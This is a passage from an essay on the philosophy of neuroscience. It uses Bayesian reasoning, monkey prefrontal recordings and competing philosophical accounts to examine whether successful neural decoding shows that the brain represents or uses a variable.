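The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which variables the brain uses pass the test divided by the rate for variables it doesn't use. The table shows how the test changes the estimate of a researcher who initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the brain uses the variable. The pass rates are hypothetical.

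| Test | Used variables that pass | Unused variables that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of use after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, highly separable area | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| A more selective test | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |

In the first row, the probability after a pass is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.105. The researcher has learned almost nothing, because nearly every variable would have passed. The more selective test misses a fifth of the used variables, but a pass triples the probability, and a second independent pass would raise it to 64 percent. Ordinary decoding would need 43 independent passes to reach 50 percent, and several decoders trained on the same recording are not independent.

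The 95 percent figure applies only to groupings of conditions that the area already distinguishes, as in the earlier calculation for mouse cortex. The figure is plausible because decoders could read all 33 of the groupings that the earlier digit network did not have to report. If the unused variables included every fact about the world, hardly any could be decoded, and successful decoding would be strong evidence that the variable at least affects the area.

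How confident we can be that the brain uses a decoded variable also depends heavily on how likely that was before decoding. The 24 conditions of the 2013 prefrontal study allow 8,388,607 dichotomies. If the monkeys used ten of them, a dichotomy picked at random would have about one chance in 840,000 of being among them. Experimenters choose to decode whether a trial tested recall or recognition because they know that the monkeys had to keep track of it. Most of the confidence that the brain uses this variable therefore comes from knowing the task rather than from the decoder.

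A failure to decode a variable is more informative than a success, but only if decoders rarely miss variables the brain uses. Suppose a variable has a 10 percent chance of being used, and a decoder misses 2 percent of used variables but decodes 95 percent of unused ones. A failure then lowers the probability that the variable is used to about 4 percent. If the decoder instead misses 5 percent of used variables, it decodes used and unused variables at the same rate, so a failure leaves the probability at 10 percent.

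Decoders sometimes miss variables. Ritchie and colleagues describe a comparison of methods in macaque cortex in which fMRI decoding could not identify individual faces from the anterior face-selective areas, even though single neurons there carry strong signals about identity. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) discusses an fMRI study of the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. Decoders could read a scene's spatial layout from this area but not its category, and the experimenters concluded that the area represents layout. The area might also represent category in a sparse code, with only a very few neurons responding to each category, which fMRI could miss.

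### Readable information as representation

One way to defend the dictum is to weaken its conclusion, so that "the area represents the variable" means only that the area holds the variable in a linearly readable format. The best argument for this comes from vision, where areas beyond the retina improve the format of the information but don't add to it. DiCarlo and Cox, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, say that the information is usually "badly formatted" rather than missing. If a single neuron could read an object's identity from an area, that area has made the identity available in a way it was not before.

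In an experiment described by Fusi and colleagues, monkeys looked for target images in sequences that also contained distractors. Inferotemporal cortex and perirhinal cortex held similar amounts of task-relevant information, but a linear readout could extract more of it from perirhinal cortex. Measuring only the total information would not have revealed this difference.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit go furthest in treating decodable information as represented. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they call a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out. Kriegeskorte and Douglas are more cautious: they call such information explicit, but write only that downstream neurons might use it and that the encoding might therefore serve as a representation.

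Researchers can apply this definition to a single recording without knowing where the area sends its output. But when neurons mix variables nonlinearly, the definition is far too broad. Area 46 would represent all 8,388,607 dichotomies of the 24 conditions. A defender could accept this, since it seems natural to say that a map of 24 towns represents all 276 distances between them, including those that nobody will ever look up. But the claim that area 46 represents the task would then mean no more than the same claim about a grouping chosen by coin toss, and it would not help explain what the monkey did.

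Random mixing also weakens the argument from vision. Making object identity readable across changes in lighting and viewpoint takes many processing steps, so readable identity is evidence of that processing. But random connections can make a grouping of 24 conditions readable without any processing devoted to that grouping.

Any definition based on information alone also leaves no room for misrepresentation, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*. Suppose someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. It seems obvious that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet its activity depends on the object's position just as reliably as before, so a decoder trained while the person wore the glasses would locate the object correctly.

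### Information that needs a receiver

The opposing view is that something counts as a representation only if another part of the system uses it. de-Wit and colleagues start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver. In their view, most neuroimaging researchers treat the experimenter as the receiver, but should instead ask what the rest of the cortex can do with the signal.

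Their example is a thermostat in which a temperature gauge sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater runs while the current flows. In another, each pulse switches the heater on if it is off and off if it is on. An engineer who recorded only the current could not work out what a pulse does without knowing how the heater responds and whether it is already running.

A neuron in primary visual cortex may fire when an edge appears. If its firing rate never affects an area that receives its output, such as V2, de-Wit and colleagues do not count that rate as information in the brain, even if it correlates with the animal's behaviour. Primary visual cortex might instead communicate through the timing of spikes or through patterns across many cells. They consider a correlation with behaviour helpful but indirect evidence, because the motor cortex that produces a button press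 probably does not receive signals from primary visual cortex.

Experimenters should intervene in one area and measure the effect on the next. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which stimulating neurons in the frontal eye field increased the information about a stimulus in the matching part of area V4. When experimenters can't intervene, they can estimate how much information the stimulus, the neural activity and the behaviour share, but this is weaker evidence because an unrecorded area could be responsible for the connection.

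Many philosophers also require that a representation be used, though they disagree about what use involves. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, notes that many accounts combine a physical vehicle, informational content and a function, and that they differ mainly in what they mean by function. She includes Nicholas Shea's account, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which ties function to outcomes that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised.

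Use is hard to define broadly enough, because animals learn many things before they have a purpose for them, such as where a stream runs. Cao's talk includes Kim Sterelny's idea of "decoupled" representations, internal states that track the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Baker and colleagues add that information can be held in memory and have its effect much later. Finding that a signal does not affect behaviour in one task therefore does not show that the animal never uses it.

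### Formats that match behaviour

Another way to make the criterion stricter is to consider how an area arranges the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give a simple case. A decoder trained to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog would work on new recordings of responses to the same two pictures, even if all the recordings came from the retina, where the two categories are thoroughly entangled. Adding more pictures does not solve the problem if the experimenter trains and tests on the same ones. Only a test on different cats and dogs can show that the area separates the categories.

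Bernardi and colleagues apply the same principle to experiments that combine several variables by testing a decoder on conditions left out of its training. A strict version of this view would count a variable as represented only if its decoder passes such a test. This criterion is far more selective than ordinary decoding, but a signal can have a convenient format and still affect nothing, as the earlier example of room brightness shows.

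Ritchie and colleagues propose to narrow this gap by using the arrangement of the activity to predict behaviour. In psychology, researchers reconstruct a "psychological space" from people's judgements of how similar various stimuli are, and use distances in that space to predict their choices and reaction times. If distances between patterns of brain activity make the same predictions, the format of the activity probably matters for the behaviour. Two lines of research follow this approach:

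- In one fMRI study, people rated the similarity of images of animals and objects. The patterns of activity that matched these ratings varied mainly along one dimension, from less to more animate, rather than falling into two separate categories.
- In two studies of object categorization, one with fMRI and one with magnetoencephalography, people responded faster when the activity lay further from a classifier's boundary. Theories of perceptual decisions predict this, because evidence far from the boundary is less ambiguous.

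An arbitrary grouping is less likely to produce either result than to be decodable. A random division of the animals and objects could well be decodable, but there is no reason why distance from its boundary should predict how fast people categorize them. The evidence is still correlational. An area that merely received a copy of the activity would have the same arrangement, which would predict categorization speed equally well. Ritchie and colleagues accept that such studies are not enough to settle what the brain represents.

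### The number of possible readouts

Fusi and colleagues are more concerned with how many different responses a downstream neuron could learn from an area's activity than with which variable the area represents. They therefore treat the ability to decode arbitrary groupings of task conditions as the main finding, rather than as a nuisance that complicates the interpretation of a decoder. They point out that separate groups of specialised neurons could hold all the information relevant to a task and still be of limited use to a linear readout. An experimenter who tested each variable separately would not notice this limitation.

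Fusi and colleagues therefore predict that when decisions depend on several variables, the areas causally linked to behaviour will be those with the highest dimensionality. Later recordings are not encouraging. In the survey of mouse cortex, separability was close to its maximum in almost every area, so it could not be used to identify the areas that matter for behaviour. In the monkeys that categorised shapes, motion and colours, dimensionality fell from the visual areas to prefrontal cortex. Neither study tested the prediction directly, because neither interfered with the areas to see which ones the behaviour depended on.

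High dimensionality is not always an advantage, either. Fusi and colleagues write that if a task depends on a single variable, the best representation encodes only that variable. The size of the repertoire therefore cannot be a general measure of how well an area represents what an animal needs.

### Two cases that separate the views

The four views differ on how to interpret two results from earlier sections. Decoders could read stimulus width from monkey prefrontal cortex early in training, although width never affected reward. In the 2013 study, decoders could still identify both remembered objects on trials where the monkeys later made a mistake.

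| What counts as representation | Width, early in training | Objects, on error trials |
|---|---|---|
| Readable information | Represented | Represented |
| Use by a receiver | No evidence of use | Depends on how one defines use |
| A privileged format | Probably not represented | Needs a further test |
| Number of possible readouts | One of many readable groupings | Readable, but within a smaller repertoire |

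Baker and colleagues discuss an example that closely parallels width. A rat looking for food in a maze may have detailed, linearly decodable information about wall texture that does not help it find the food. That information could become useful if the rat looked for a good place to climb out. Width could likewise have become useful to the monkeys if the rule had changed, so the early signal might qualify as used under a broad definition that includes decoupled representations. A narrower definition requires an effect on a receiver, and nobody has looked for such an effect.

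Taken strictly, the format criterion would imply that early in training, prefrontal cortex did not represent colour, shape or their XOR, even though decoders could read all three. The neurons' selectivity at that stage did not differ significantly from the random model, in which the three have equally strong signals. A decoder trained to read shape from blue stimuli would then perform at chance on green ones, as in the tetrahedron arrangement. Decoders for colour and the XOR would fail in the same way. So would a decoder for width if width mixed as strongly with the other features, though the model did not cover this. The XOR would begin to meet the criterion only as it came to dominate the activity.

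Specificity, as Pohl and colleagues define it, gives a more gradual result. They note that a response with mixed selectivity is specific only to the combination of the features that affect it. Suppose that early in training each of the eight combinations of colour, shape and width evokes its own noiseless pattern. The activity then has three bits of variation, and width and the XOR each account for one, so both have a specificity of one third. If training left only two patterns, one for each value of the XOR, the XOR's specificity would rise to 1 and width would no longer be decodable. A decoder for the XOR would score 100 percent in both cases. The recorded activity changed in this direction, but not to this extent.

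Pohl and colleagues also suggest that if a signal is especially strong when the task requires it, the brain may be using it. The XOR signal persisted while the width signal faded, which modestly supports the idea that the brain used the XOR but doesn't show whether it used width in the early sessions.

People who think a signal must be used to count as a representation disagree about the error trials. If the signal has to affect a receiver on each occasion, then whether area 46 represented the objects on a failed trial depends on whether its signal affected a receiver on that trial, which the recordings do not show. If the signal only needs to have the right function, it keeps that function even when it fails to perform it, just as a blocked pipe is still a water pipe. Area 46 would then represent the objects on error trials as long as other areas normally rely on it for information about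 them.

The error trials provide part of the evidence for the format criterion. Decoders trained on correct trials worked equally well on error trials, so the signal for each object kept its direction when the monkey failed. To find out whether that direction also stays the same across other conditions, researchers could train a decoder for the first object on trials with some second objects and test it on trials with different second objects, separately for correct and error trials.

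The number of possible readouts best describes the error trials, because it fell when the monkeys failed. It is less helpful for interpreting what a wider range of readouts means, because decoders could read more groupings before the monkeys learned the rule than afterwards, when they performed better.

### Disagreement about the word itself

Part of this dispute is about what "representation" means. According to the 2025 Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers across the cognitive sciences and concluded that they use the term in a confused and unclear way. Favela and Machery later suggested that slightly different uses might be acceptable and might even help disciplines communicate.

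In the episode, Cao was willing to let neuroscientists use the word "representation" for activity that has little to do with mental representations such as thoughts. She objected only to switching between the two meanings and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't" (The Transmitter, 2025). Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the meanings apart.

Baker and colleagues try to make the differences explicit instead of choosing a definition. Their group includes Cao and Kriegeskorte, and they write that no single concept may satisfy even all of the paper's authors. They distinguish three levels:

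- At the first level, a state represents anything about which it carries information, as long as the connection is not spurious. A person's heart rate would then represent how excited they are.
- At the second, the information must be useful for the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. Linear decoding is a standard method at this level.
- At the third, the system must actually use the information.

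Each level suits different research, so Baker and colleagues do not regard the later levels as more correct. For example, computer scientists who compare the layers of a network can work at the first level without deciding whether the activations are representations in a stricter sense.

They also point out that the first level leaves it unclear what a state represents. A cell in primary visual cortex that responds to edges could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or an element of a texture, since its activity correlates with all three. The width signal is ambiguous in the same way. A broad shape covers more of the screen than a narrow one unless the experimenters adjusted for this, so the neurons might be responding to size or total light. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a philosophical paper from 2025, treats labels like "width" as a gloss that helps readers understand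 the research's broad significance, and describes this as a form of marketing. On this account, the activity provides downstream systems with information about the environment.

The philosopher Andrew Richmond recommends asking what the notion of representation does for neuroscience before asking what a representation is. For the early recordings from the XOR experiment, the answer depends on what a researcher wants to explain. It may be enough that the width information was readable if the researcher wants to explain how a monkey could later have learned a rule based on width. But to explain why the monkey looked away on a particular trial, the researcher would have to show that the width signal affected that decision.
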